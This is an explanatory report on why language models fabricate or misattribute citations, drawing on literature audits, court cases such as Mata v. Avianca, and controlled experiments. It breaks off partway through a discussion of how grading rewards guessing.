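# How language models mishandle sources, attribution and coherence

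## How a language model handles sources and reasoning

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and it can then answer questions, summarise documents or draft a report with references. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are assistants built on such models. Their answers often include attributions, which are statements of where information came from, such as a citation, a link or the phrase "you said earlier". Because of how a model produces text, an attribution can be wrong while the rest of the answer is right, and a wrong one can look exactly like a correct one.

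### Text, one token at a time

Models work on tokens, which are whole numbers standing for words, parts of words and punctuation marks. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how software at OpenAI turns the prompt (the text given to the model) into a sequence of tokens, the model produces new tokens one after another, and the software turns those back into text.

At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the sequence. Then the model computes again. For a passage of n tokens this amounts to

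P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given". Nothing in the formula refers to a library. Suppose the text so far ends with "as shown by". A surname is now likely, then a year in brackets, then a title made of words that suit the topic. Each piece is probable given the pieces before it, and the finished reference may describe a work that nobody wrote. The reference to a famous paper can come out correctly by the same route, because its title occurred many times in the training text. Common ways of training and grading models also give a guess more credit than a blank, which does not help.

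Software can tie a citation to a real page. OpenAI's developer guide *Citation formatting* describes a method in which the model writes a marker containing a search result's identifier, which the developer's program then looks up. OpenAI's web search tool returns each cited page's address and title, along with the citation's position in the answer. Anthropic's documentation page *Citations* describes a similar method for documents that a developer supplies. The software splits the documents into sentences, the model writes its citations in a standard format, and the software converts each one into a quoted passage with a location, such as a page number.

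An earlier version of Anthropic's *Citations* described the results as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". This guarantee is useful because a valid pointer cannot lead to a document that never existed. But the model still selects the passage for each claim by producing tokens, so the pointer may lead to a passage about something else. Some claims may get no pointer at all, and Anthropic tells developers who extract data this way to check that each value has a citation.

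### Training memory and the context window

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. The weights store what the model retains from its training text, which researchers call parametric memory. They ordinarily hold no usable record of which document contributed which fact. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, describe models as "often oblivious to the source(s)" of their knowledge. They blame standard pretraining, the long first stage of training, because it takes no account of attribution. A model can get better at predicting the next word of an encyclopedia article without identifying the article.

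This is usual practice, but it isn't inevitable. Khalifa and colleagues propose inserting a unique identifier into each training document and then teaching the model to give the identifier along with its answer. Another approach searches the training data without changing the model. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents software that finds word-for-word matches between an answer from OLMo, a family of open models, and the training documents. The software needs access to the complete training data, which outsiders do not have for most commercial models. A match also shows only that the same words occur in some document, and the model may have learned them elsewhere.

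The context window is the text a model can read at once: instructions, conversation, documents and the model's own output so far. A source in the context window often has its title above it, which the model can copy. But the model still has to match each statement to the right document, perhaps among fifty, several of them about the same event.

Documents usually get into the context window through retrieval, in which software searches the web or a private collection for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. The model can then cite these passages, but as Khalifa and colleagues point out, there is no guarantee that it relies on them. It can still answer from memory. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) examines cases where the two conflict, such as when a passage gives an object's colour as purple and memory favours green. A reader can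 then tell from the answer which one prevailed, but not when passage and memory agree, because both lead to the same words. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) takes its title from cases where they agree.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the claim, and a correct citation is also faithful if the passage influenced the claim. A model that answers from memory and then attaches a passage that agrees has cited correctly but not faithfully, which researchers call post-rationalisation. To detect this, Abbas and colleagues replace a fact in the passages with a false one and ask the question again. The model used the passages if the false fact appears in its new answer, and memory if the original fact does.

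Abbas and colleagues hold that a passage cannot confirm a claim unless the model drew the claim from it. That seems too strong for a reader who only wants to check a date, because the passage does contain the date. The danger is greater when documents change, because a model that answers from memory may give last year's price and cite this week's price list.

### Role markers, the harness and chain of thought

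A person using an assistant sees a two-sided conversation, but the model receives one long sequence of tokens. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles that sequence, runs the model's tools, such as web search, and passes on the model's output. Role markers in the sequence keep the contributions apart by labelling each message with a type of sender. OpenAI's (2025) guide to the Harmony format for the gpt-oss models lists five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends. The roles also determine which instruction takes priority in a conflict, with system ranked highest and tool lowest.

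The sentence "you asked for a shorter version" is an attribution, like a citation, because it assigns some text in the context window to the user.

One label can cover text from different sources. An early version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2024), a document on how its models should behave, describes "user" as both input from end users and "a catch-all for data". Bolin describes how the harness in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, adds messages with the user role that the person did not type into the conversation. Before the person's first message, it inserts one that describes the working folder, and it may insert another with instructions gathered from several places.

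The sequence also grows. The harness appends the result of each tool call, and at every new turn it resends the whole history, including the model's earlier answers. When the history gets too long, the harness replaces it with something shorter. In an early version of Codex, this was a summary that the model had written. If the model writes "you said" after that, it is relying on its own paraphrase of what the user said.

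Many models also write out a chain of thought, the reasoning that comes before or with an answer. It consists of tokens like the rest of the output, and each token depends on the earlier ones, so writing down intermediate results can improve the answer by letting the model build on them. The chain of thought may not show how the model reached the answer, and researchers call it faithful only when it does. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) argues that a model asked to explain itself returns probable text without access to the mechanisms that the text describes.

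The Harmony guide puts the chain of thought in a separate channel and says developers should generally drop the old reasoning from the input once the model has given its final answer. If a user then asks "how did you get that?", the model writes a new explanation without access to its earlier reasoning.

### One citation and five ways to get it wrong

Take a sentence from an imaginary report on school hours, with an equally imaginary source:

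> Starting school 45 minutes later increases pupils' sleep by half an hour a night (Varga and Lund, 2019).

A language model may cite an article that does not exist. Such a fabricated reference can be found by searching a library catalogue or the journal's own site for the authors, title and year together. All the details have to match, since an invented title can appear with the names of real researchers. A program can do most of this checking. A failed search is weaker evidence of fabrication for a local report or a vanished web page than for a journal article.

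Or the article exists, but Varga and Lund studied attendance and never measured sleep, so the citation is unsupported. Looking up the article won't reveal this error. Somebody has to read it or run a program that can compare meanings. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts incorrect citations into nine categories and separates those that take an understanding of the text to detect from those that do not. It counts an altered number, a swapped name or a reversed finding among the easier ones, and puts a claim for which the source has no evidence at all in the harder group. A checker has to understand the whole source to establish that the evidence is absent.

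The half-hour figure may also be genuine but misattributed. It could come from, say, a health ministry survey that sat next to the article in the context window. A checker who reads Varga and Lund will discover the error, but has to go through the other documents to find the figure's source. The error is harder to catch if Varga and Lund quote the ministry's figure in their introduction, because a search of the article for "half an hour" will then succeed, and only a reader who follows the quotation back will credit the ministry.

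Now suppose that Varga and Lund did write about sleep, and reported that pupils at two schools with a later start slept about half an hour longer, possibly for other reasons. The number and names are correct, but "increases" in the model's sentence turns a difference between a few schools into a general effect with a known cause. Catching this error requires comparing the strength and scope of the two sentences, including which pupils and how many schools they cover and how sure the researchers were. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that write and check papers. A claim auditor makes this comparison, and a separate citation auditor looks for citations of the wrong paper.

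Finally, the source may fully support the sentence, while page two of the same report contains the claim that a later start makes no difference to sleep. Reading Varga and Lund won't reveal this contradiction. The checker has to compare the report's sentences with each other, and even then learns only that something is wrong. One of the two statements may be false, or they may be about different age groups without making that clear.

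### Coherence, support and truth

The last failure is incoherence, which means that parts of the text are inconsistent with each other. The others concern provenance and support, where support means that a source backs the claim. None of these failures shows whether the claim is true. For example, a later start might well give pupils half an hour more sleep even if Varga and Lund never existed.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) provides a standard test of whether a source supports a statement. A passage P supports a statement s if an ordinary hearer would agree to "According to P, s". In one example, the passage says that George Harrison was born in February 1943 and that the album *Wonderwall Music* was released in November 1968. The statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out passes the test because the hearer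 can work out his age from the dates. A bare "he was 25 years old" must first be expanded to name Harrison and the album's release. Researchers build scores for citation quality on judgments of this kind. The test deliberately excludes whether the source is right, which Rashkin and colleagues leave to other measures.

Coherence guarantees even less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* discusses a classic objection, which goes back to Bertrand Russell, to the view that truth consists in coherence. The proposition "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" fits perfectly well into some set of propositions. It is easy to write one:

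> In the spring of 1817 Jane Austen quarrelled with a lodger, who died of arsenic a week later. A Winchester jury convicted Austen of murder, and the execution took place in July. The family then spread a story about a long illness, which is why the biographies leave out the trial.

The sentences agree with each other, and the last one explains why evidence is missing, but the story is false. Austen did die in Winchester that July, of an illness. If an old pamphlet made the same accusation, citing it would give the story support as well as coherence, but wouldn't make it true. A true statement can also have a citation that doesn't support it, such as a history of the railways cited for Austen's death in 1817.

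Defenders of the coherence theory reply that truth requires agreement with what people actually believe, and nobody believes the story of the hanging. Even if that reply succeeds in philosophy, it gives little reason to trust a generated report. The model produced each sentence using the earlier ones as input, so we should expect the sentences to largely agree whether or not they are true. Chacón Sartori makes the general point that one can assess coherence without looking at the world.

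### "Hallucination" and "confabulation"

False or invented output is commonly called "hallucination". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that in psychiatry a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and language models have no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation", which means producing incorrect details without recognising them as incorrect or intending to deceive, though they concede that fewer people know the word. According to *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026), human and machine confabulation are similar in behaviour, chiefly in how they fill gaps, but their underlying mechanisms differ.

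Usage of "confabulation" has not settled either. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature* in 2024, reserves the word for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer may change when the same question is asked again. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) applies it to errors that persist whatever one changes at the time of answering, which is nearly the opposite. A reader can apply the terms "fabricated reference", "unsupported citation" and "misattribution" by looking at the text and its sources, without a theory of what happened inside the model.

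## Invented references in scientific papers and court filings

The fabricated reference is the easiest of the errors in the school-hours example to count, because a program can search a catalogue for the title, and science and law both have good catalogues. In May 2026 two research groups published audits of the scientific literature, each covering about 2.5 million papers. One group estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained about 147,000 fabricated references. The other found 4,046 in papers from a little over three years.

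### Counting references that match nothing

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the larger estimate in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, using 111 million references from four collections. Three of the collections host preprints, papers that authors post without waiting for peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds peer-reviewed biomedical articles, and the researchers randomly sampled 10% of those published since 2020.

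The researchers' program extracts the title from each reference and looks for it in an index built from two large catalogues of academic work, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, allowing for small differences in spelling. This matched 95.1% of the references. Most of the failures that the researchers checked by hand were either non-academic sources or titles whose beginning or end the program had misread. So they used a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove the non-academic sources, which left 2.33% unmatched. A second attempt at reading the titles reduced that to 1.54%. Finally, they searched for the remainder in Google Scholar and accepted a reference if there was a clear match or if several papers cited a work with the same title. This last rule is lenient, since a fabricated title passes once enough authors have copied it.

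Even then, some of the unmatched references were to real works that the catalogues had missed. The researchers therefore did not call them all fabricated. The unmatched share had stayed roughly level until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and they took that level to be the error rate of their own method. Only the excess counts as fabrication:

fabricated share in month t = unmatched share in month t − usual unmatched share before 2023

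Suppose that 50 in every 10,000 references matched nothing in 2021 (a made-up baseline), and 89 did in August 2025. The excess is 39 in 10,000, or 0.39%. The researchers use a regression, but the idea is the same. Epidemiologists estimate excess deaths this way, and can say roughly how many people an epidemic killed without knowing which ones. Similarly, this method cannot tell whether any particular reference is fabricated.

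A smaller audit shows how misleading a raw list of unmatched references would be. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, three conferences on language technology. For two titles, their program finds d, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one into the other, and computes

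similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer title)

The program flagged a reference if no title in the databases scored 0.9 or more. It flagged references in 2,950 papers. The researchers checked these papers by hand and found a fabricated reference in only 295, a tenth of them. About one in twenty of the papers with a single flagged reference contained a fabrication, compared with all ten of the papers with nine or more.

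Of the 295 papers, 20 were from 2024 and 275 from 2025. The 275 made up 2.6% of that year's papers at these conferences, where many authors study language models. The definition is slightly wider than this report's, since it includes references that resemble a real paper but get at least two details wrong, such as the authors and the venue. But the program checked only references that mentioned arXiv or an ACL conference, so it will have missed others.

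Zhao and colleagues' results for August 2025, the last month of their arXiv data, were as follows.

| Collection | References examined, all years | Fabricated share, August 2025 | Fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million (10% sample) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

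The SSRN rate stands out, but 767 is 1.91% of only about 40,000 references. The PubMed Central sample averages fewer than 300,000 references a month, and 0.27% of that is only about 800, so the researchers must have scaled up from it. With that scaling, PubMed Central supplies nearly two thirds of the month's total.

They estimated the figure for the whole year by assuming that the trends continued to December. The result was 146,932, which is much more precise than the method allows. A fair estimate would be "about 147,000, if nothing changed in the autumn".

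### Who cites invented work, and who gets the credit

The fabricated references are spread thinly across many papers. In PubMed Central, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references match nothing rose by 1.4 percentage points over the period, while the share in which at least half match nothing rose by 0.02 points. On arXiv, the increases were 3.6 and 0.1 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a small number of offenders cannot account for the rise. That seems right for three of the collections, but less so for SSRN, where the share of papers with at least half their references unmatched rose by 2 points.

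Invented references are hard to notice because a typical affected paper has only one or two among its real sources. A reviewer who doesn't know the subfield has no reason to question them.

The researchers can't tell which unmatched references are invented, so to find out who cites invented work, they give each unmatched reference two probabilities. In the example above, 39 of the 89 unmatched references are excess, so each of the 89 has a probability p of 39/89, or 0.44, of being fabricated and a probability q of 0.56 of being an ordinary failure to match. A regression then estimates how a characteristic of the citing paper varies with p, keeping the effect of q separate.

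By this method, papers with fabricated references had last authors who had published much less before 2023 than the last authors on comparable papers: 62% less on arXiv, 63% on bioRxiv, 73% on SSRN and 27% in PubMed Central. Single authors and small teams also had higher rates of fabricated references. By 2025 the gap in output had closed, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that language models let inexperienced or careless researchers produce more papers. Some of the catching up would probably have happened anyway, because early-career researchers tend to publish more three years later.

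The names in fabricated references are often invented too, and are 22% less likely than names in real references to match an existing researcher. When they do match someone, that person has on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than authors named in comparable real references, and is somewhat more likely to have a male name. This is unsurprising, since prominent researchers' names occur often in the training data. The real references in the same papers also lean towards prominent authors, though Zhao and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. If it holds up, language models may be shifting far more credit to prominent researchers through real references than through fabricated ones.

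Existing safeguards stop only a few fabricated references. In August 2025, an estimated 2.2% of the references in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected were fabricated, several times the rate in accepted ones. But 78.8% of the fabricated references were in manuscripts the moderators accepted. Moderators do not audit reference lists, so they presumably turned down the rejected papers for other faults.

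Journals also missed most of the fabricated references. The researchers compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. This figure excludes preprints that journals rejected, so it measures only how well journals clean up the papers they accept. A journal's impact is also a weak guide to its rate of fabricated references. The rate was clearly higher in the bottom tenth of journals by impact and clearly lower in the top tenth, but among the rest it ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

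Once a fabricated reference is in print, Google Scholar may list it as a cited work. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries for publications that don't exist. Someone who looks up a suspicious title there may therefore find it. The audit's own program may also find it, and its last step treats a title as real if several papers cite it.

### Why the *Lancet* count is so much smaller

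The smaller count comes from a letter to *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), they used the open-access part of PubMed Central from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. Of its 125.6 million references, they checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed assigns to each article.

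CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how a program checked each reference by retrieving the record for its identifier and comparing the two. If they did not match and filters found no harmless explanation, the program searched four databases for the cited work. A work that appeared in none of them counted as fabricated, while one that existed under another identifier counted as a reference error.

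This procedure found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one. By 2025 it was one paper in 458, and in early 2026 (up to mid-February) one in 277. Nine in ten of the affected papers had only one or two, but in a 2025 paper on a urological surgery technique, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated.

The number of papers each group covered explains little of the difference between their totals. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone is twice the entire *Lancet* count. At the end of 2025, Topaz's team was finding 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which is one in 7,700 references at about 39 verified references per paper. Zhao and colleagues' rate was 0.27%, or one in 370. The two rates differ by a factor of about twenty, although the groups studied much the same literature.

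The identifiers are probably the main reason. An article that does not exist has no PubMed identifier, so a fabricated reference could enter the *Lancet* audit only if it carried another article's identifier. The model may have made up the number, or a publisher's software may have attached the nearest match, as a commenter suspects below Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Most of the fabrications are probably among the 28.5 million references without an identifier, which Topaz's team left out.

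The two methods also err in different directions. Of the references that the *Lancet* audit flagged as fabricated, 91% really were (its precision), but the team did not estimate recall, the share of all fabrications that it caught. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter left out considerable detail about its methods. Zhao and colleagues could have counted too much, because anything else that raised the unmatched share after 2022, such as authors citing more obscure or more recent works, would look like fabrication. But it would be odd for that to happen in four collections at once, across different fields and with different software for reading the references. The *Lancet* count is best taken as a minimum, and Zhao and colleagues' estimate as a better but rougher guide to the size of the problem.

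Publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the papers that Topaz's team identified. In a commentary published with the letter, two former journal editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argue for retracting any paper with a fabricated reference. Topaz would retract a paper only if the fabricated references are central to its conclusions, and correct it otherwise. That seems the better rule, because most of these papers have only one or two fabricated references and retracting them could remove sound data from the literature.

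Checking references before peer review, as Topaz's team recommends, would take less effort. The publisher Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends manuscripts with doubtful references back to their authors and usually rejects those with more than a few. Manuscripts with several suspect references are probably the ones to check first, because Sakai and colleagues found a fabrication in about three quarters of the papers in which their program flagged four or more references.

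### Is AI the cause?

The evidence against language models is circumstantial, because none of these researchers observed anyone writing a paper. Fabricated references did begin to increase after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but the steep rise came only in mid-2024. Topaz's team attributes the delay to publishing, which takes 100 to 200 days from submission. But 200 days from ChatGPT's release ends in June 2023, so publishing time explains the delay only if most authors started using language models around the end of 2023. Preprints also show the steep rise in mid-2024, even though they usually appear within days.

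Zhao and colleagues suggest that the change came with AI search and research assistants, which add citations automatically. This is possible, but these tools retrieve real pages, so they should invent fewer references. Researchers may instead have needed a year or so to start trusting chatbots with their reference lists. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

Zhao and colleagues estimated the use of language models from the wording of arXiv abstracts and found that subfields with higher estimated use had more fabricated references (r = 0.44). Estimated use accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. The correlation also holds for individual papers. It could have a common cause, since a hurried author may both polish the abstract with a chatbot and copy references without checking them.

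Paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, are another possible explanation for the fabricated references. Topaz's team found the same two core authors on 11 papers in a single surgical journal in 2025, on topics from gene editing to gut bacteria, with 15 fabricated references between them. That is only one or two per paper, so finding just a few fabricated references in a paper does not rule out a mill. But fabricated references were rare before 2023, even though mills had long been in business. If mill papers now contain many more, the most likely reason is that mills have started using language models too. Mills are also an unlikely source of 105 affected papers in the main proceedings of EMNLP 2025 and their companion volume.

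Careless copying is another possible explanation. Sakai and colleagues warn that authors can pick up a false entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager. But copying only spreads references that a person or program has already invented, and authors also copied carelessly before 2023, which Zhao and colleagues' baseline takes into account. Copying does not easily explain the urology paper's references either. According to CIDRAP, the fabricated references suited the paper's narrow topic, named real urologists and were dated 2023 or 2024. Laboratory tests confirm that language models easily produce references like these.

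So AI is very probably the main cause of the rise in invented references in the literature as a whole, but this doesn't show how any single one came about. Sakai and colleagues reasonably advise against penalising authors because of a fabricated reference alone.

### Court filings

A court can largely avoid asking what caused a fake citation, because a lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for the cases it cites. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that they stood by the cases when the court and the other side questioned them, and handed in copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. On 22 June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm, and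 ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

Castel attached one of the fakes, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to the ruling as a warning. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the main American legal databases, then took in the full text of *Varghese* and added links to its citations, which led to other fake cases. Within days they replaced the text with an image. They now put a warning on decisions that discuss suspected fake citations and try not to link them.

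Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has tracked court decisions involving invented material in a database since April 2025. It includes a case if a court found or implied that a party relied on such material. As an exception, it also includes some decisions where someone alleged AI use but the court did not confirm it, which Charlotin describes as a judgment call. The total is therefore not a count of proven AI use.

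The database's entries classify errors by type. The entry for *Mata* lists ten instances of invented case law, one of false quotation and seven of misrepresented case law. An invented case is a fabricated reference, a false quotation attributes to a real judgment words it does not contain, and a misrepresented case is an unsupported citation.

According to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), Charlotin's database held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, up from 1,455 in mid-May. But the number of new cases has been falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits better AI models and tools for most of the decline, and does not consider the problem a major one. The recent figures may still rise as more decisions come to light. The database can only include cases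 where somebody noticed the error and the court wrote about it, so a shift from invented cases to subtler mistakes would also look like an improvement.

According to UNC Law Library, about 40% of the 1,058 American cases in the database in early June 2026 involved lawyers, and about 60% involved people representing themselves.

One of the lawyers appeared in *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal that the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on 20 March 2026. The husband's brief relied repeatedly on "Kennedy v. Kennedy". A case of that name exists, but it has a different citation, does not discuss parenting time and does not contain the passage the brief quotes. The brief also cited *Simons v. Simons*, a real decision, on when a court should reverse a refusal to award attorney fees. The citation was correct, but *Simons* does not address that question.

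The court listed 20 problem authorities from the brief and described only four as fictitious cases. Another six had incorrect citations. The other ten were real cases, statutes or court rules, but the brief attributed invented quotations or wrong holdings to them. A program that only checked whether each authority existed would not have flagged these ten.

The wife's side found the errors and asked the court to strike the brief. The husband's lawyer denied using AI and blamed careless copying from Westlaw, a cracked laptop screen and the filing of a wrong draft. The court did not believe that the lawyer had filed the wrong draft, and pointed out that careless copying could not explain quotations that appear nowhere in Nebraska law. After checking that the lower court had made no plain error that harmed the husband, it struck the brief, dismissed the appeal and referred the lawyer for disciplinary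 investigation.

The court did not decide whether AI had been used, and held that the outcome would be the same either way. The filings were nevertheless described as AI-authored in the headline of Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026). That description appears to have been correct. According to VinciWorks' *When AI lies*, the lawyer later admitted using generative AI, called the earlier denial a "grave error of judgment", and received an indefinite suspension while disciplinary proceedings continued.

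In both *Mata* and *Prososki* the opposing side questioned the citations. Lawyers have a strong motive to look up the cases cited against their client, while a peer reviewer has no comparable reason to look up forty references. Some courts now make the filing party do more of the checking. In late May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Software can do much of the looking up, and *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for this. But somebody still has to read *Simons* to find out whether it is about attorney fees.

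## Experiments on when and why models invent references

In controlled experiments, researchers ask models for references and look up each one, so they know which model invented a reference and what it had been asked for. An audit of published papers can't show either, because it finds the reference long after someone typed the prompt.

### Ten models and a reading list

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, sent the same prompts on topics from four academic fields to ten commercial models without web search. Some prompts asked for the most influential papers on a topic and others for recent advances. Naser ran each prompt three times, and the models returned 69,557 references.

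A program searched three catalogues for each reference and scored the closest match out of 100, with up to 60 points for the title and 20 each for the authors and the year. A reference needed 80 points to count as real. By this rule, 41.7% of the references were fabricated. The rate was 26.6% in language technology and AI, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science and 50.1% in structural engineering. Naser suspects the order reflects the training data, since AI researchers post most of their papers online and structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals.

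The rule is too strict, though. When Naser had another model check a sample on the web, 71 of the 75 references that had scored between 65 and 79 were real. Lowering the threshold to 65 reduces the overall share to 17.4%.

| Model | Fabricated share, 80 points needed | Fabricated share, 65 points needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
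| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The right-hand column is probably closer to the truth, and it moves Kimi K2.5 from sixth place to last. Under both rules, GPT-5-mini did better than the older GPT-4o-mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5, so a newer model is not always safer. Naser left out the developers' largest models and their reasoning models.

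All ten models fabricated references more often when the prompt asked for recent papers (74.1% across all models) than when it asked for influential ones (55.0%). The rate for all references was lower than both, at 41.7%, so some references must have come from other kinds of prompt. Naser also had the models choose papers from a supplied list, which leaves little room for invention, and those answers may have lowered the overall rate. If so, the table understates how often the models invent references from memory.

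The models explained the same topics in a further 3,030 control answers and gave no references. The control prompt told them not to cite papers, so the result shows only that they followed that instruction. It doesn't support Naser's conclusion that models fabricate references only because people ask for them. A better control prompt would not have mentioned citations.

The main prompt told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed and to list at least eight, two instructions that could conflict. GPT-5-mini returned about half as many references as most of the other models, and Naser suggests that its training may have taught it to cite only when confident.

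In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) varied how strictly prompts required citations. They had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write 36 academic-style documents. Stricter requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references, while prompts without requirements more often led to unsupported claims. The sample is small, but the trade-off makes sense, because a model that has to cite a source for every claim may invent one, whereas a model without that requirement can leave the claim uncited. Removing the requirement doesn't make the claim more accurate, and it leaves the reader without a source to check.

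### Why the rates vary between experiments

*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest range of fabrication rates. It asked 13 models for references in 40 subfields of computer science, and the share that were fabricated ran from 14.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. The rate was 21.8% for Claude Sonnet 4, 50.9% for GPT-5 and 59.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Both experiments tested DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. DeepSeek-V3.1 fabricated 14.2% of its references in Xu and colleagues' experiment, close to its rate under Naser's looser matching rule. Llama 4 Maverick fabricated 45.8% in Xu and colleagues' experiment but only 11.8% or 33.5% in Naser's, depending on the rule. A fabrication rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model, prompt, subject and matching rule, and it would be a mistake to quote "14 to 95%" as the general error rate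 of language models.

Xu and colleagues required a fixed number of references in a fixed format, which may have raised the fabrication rates they measured. But asking for 30 references at a time instead of 10 had no consistent effect, so the size of the quota does not explain much. Combining online search with step-by-step reasoning made no consistent difference either. Example papers in the prompt could also contribute to fabrication. Grok 4 Fast fabricated all its references in artificial intelligence, mostly by combining parts of those examples.

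Of the references dated 2000, 27.6% were fabricated, compared with 98.8% of those dated 2025. This fits Naser's result for recent work. A new paper has had little time to be mentioned in other texts, and may have come out after the model's training cutoff.

### Real papers with wrong details

Many of these references are distorted versions of real ones. In Naser's data, 58.3% of the references that failed the strict rule scored between 65 and 79, and only 6.0% scored below 30. Scores in the middle of the range are harder to interpret, because an invented title made of a field's usual words will resemble some title in a large catalogue.

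*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) avoided this problem by starting with real papers. The researchers gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and authors of 931 papers and asked for BibTeX entries, the structured records that many scientists use to produce reference lists. The models could search the web. The researchers checked nine fields in each entry, such as the year, journal and page numbers, and separated invented values from those that belonged to a different paper.

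Only 50.9% of the entries were fully correct, but invention was rare. Of the fields checked, 10.1% were missing, 3.5% were partly right, 1.8% were invented and 1.0% were taken from another paper. The researchers classed 14 of the 1,372 faulty entries as wholesale substitutions, in which the model had described a different paper. Most of the other faulty entries would pass a search by title.

Web search did not make up for the models' unfamiliarity with recent papers. The models got 92.7% of the reference fields right for highly cited papers and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, although they searched in more than 97% of the recent cases. Accuracy on page numbers fell from 93.2% to 41.4%. The models can evidently find a page about a paper and still fail to copy its details correctly.

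Rao and Callison-Burch tested a repair in which a program, rather than the model, fetches the paper's record from a bibliographic database. The model then compares the record with the first draft of the entry, field by field. This raised the share of fully correct entries to 78.3% and introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct. When GPT-5 and Claude had to search, call the database and write the entry in a single process, they introduced errors into 4.8% of those fields.

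### When a guess beats a blank

Why does a model write down a doubtful reference when it could say that it doesn't have one? Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If p is the probability that the model's answer is correct, and a wrong answer costs L points, then

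expected score of answering = p − (1 − p) × L

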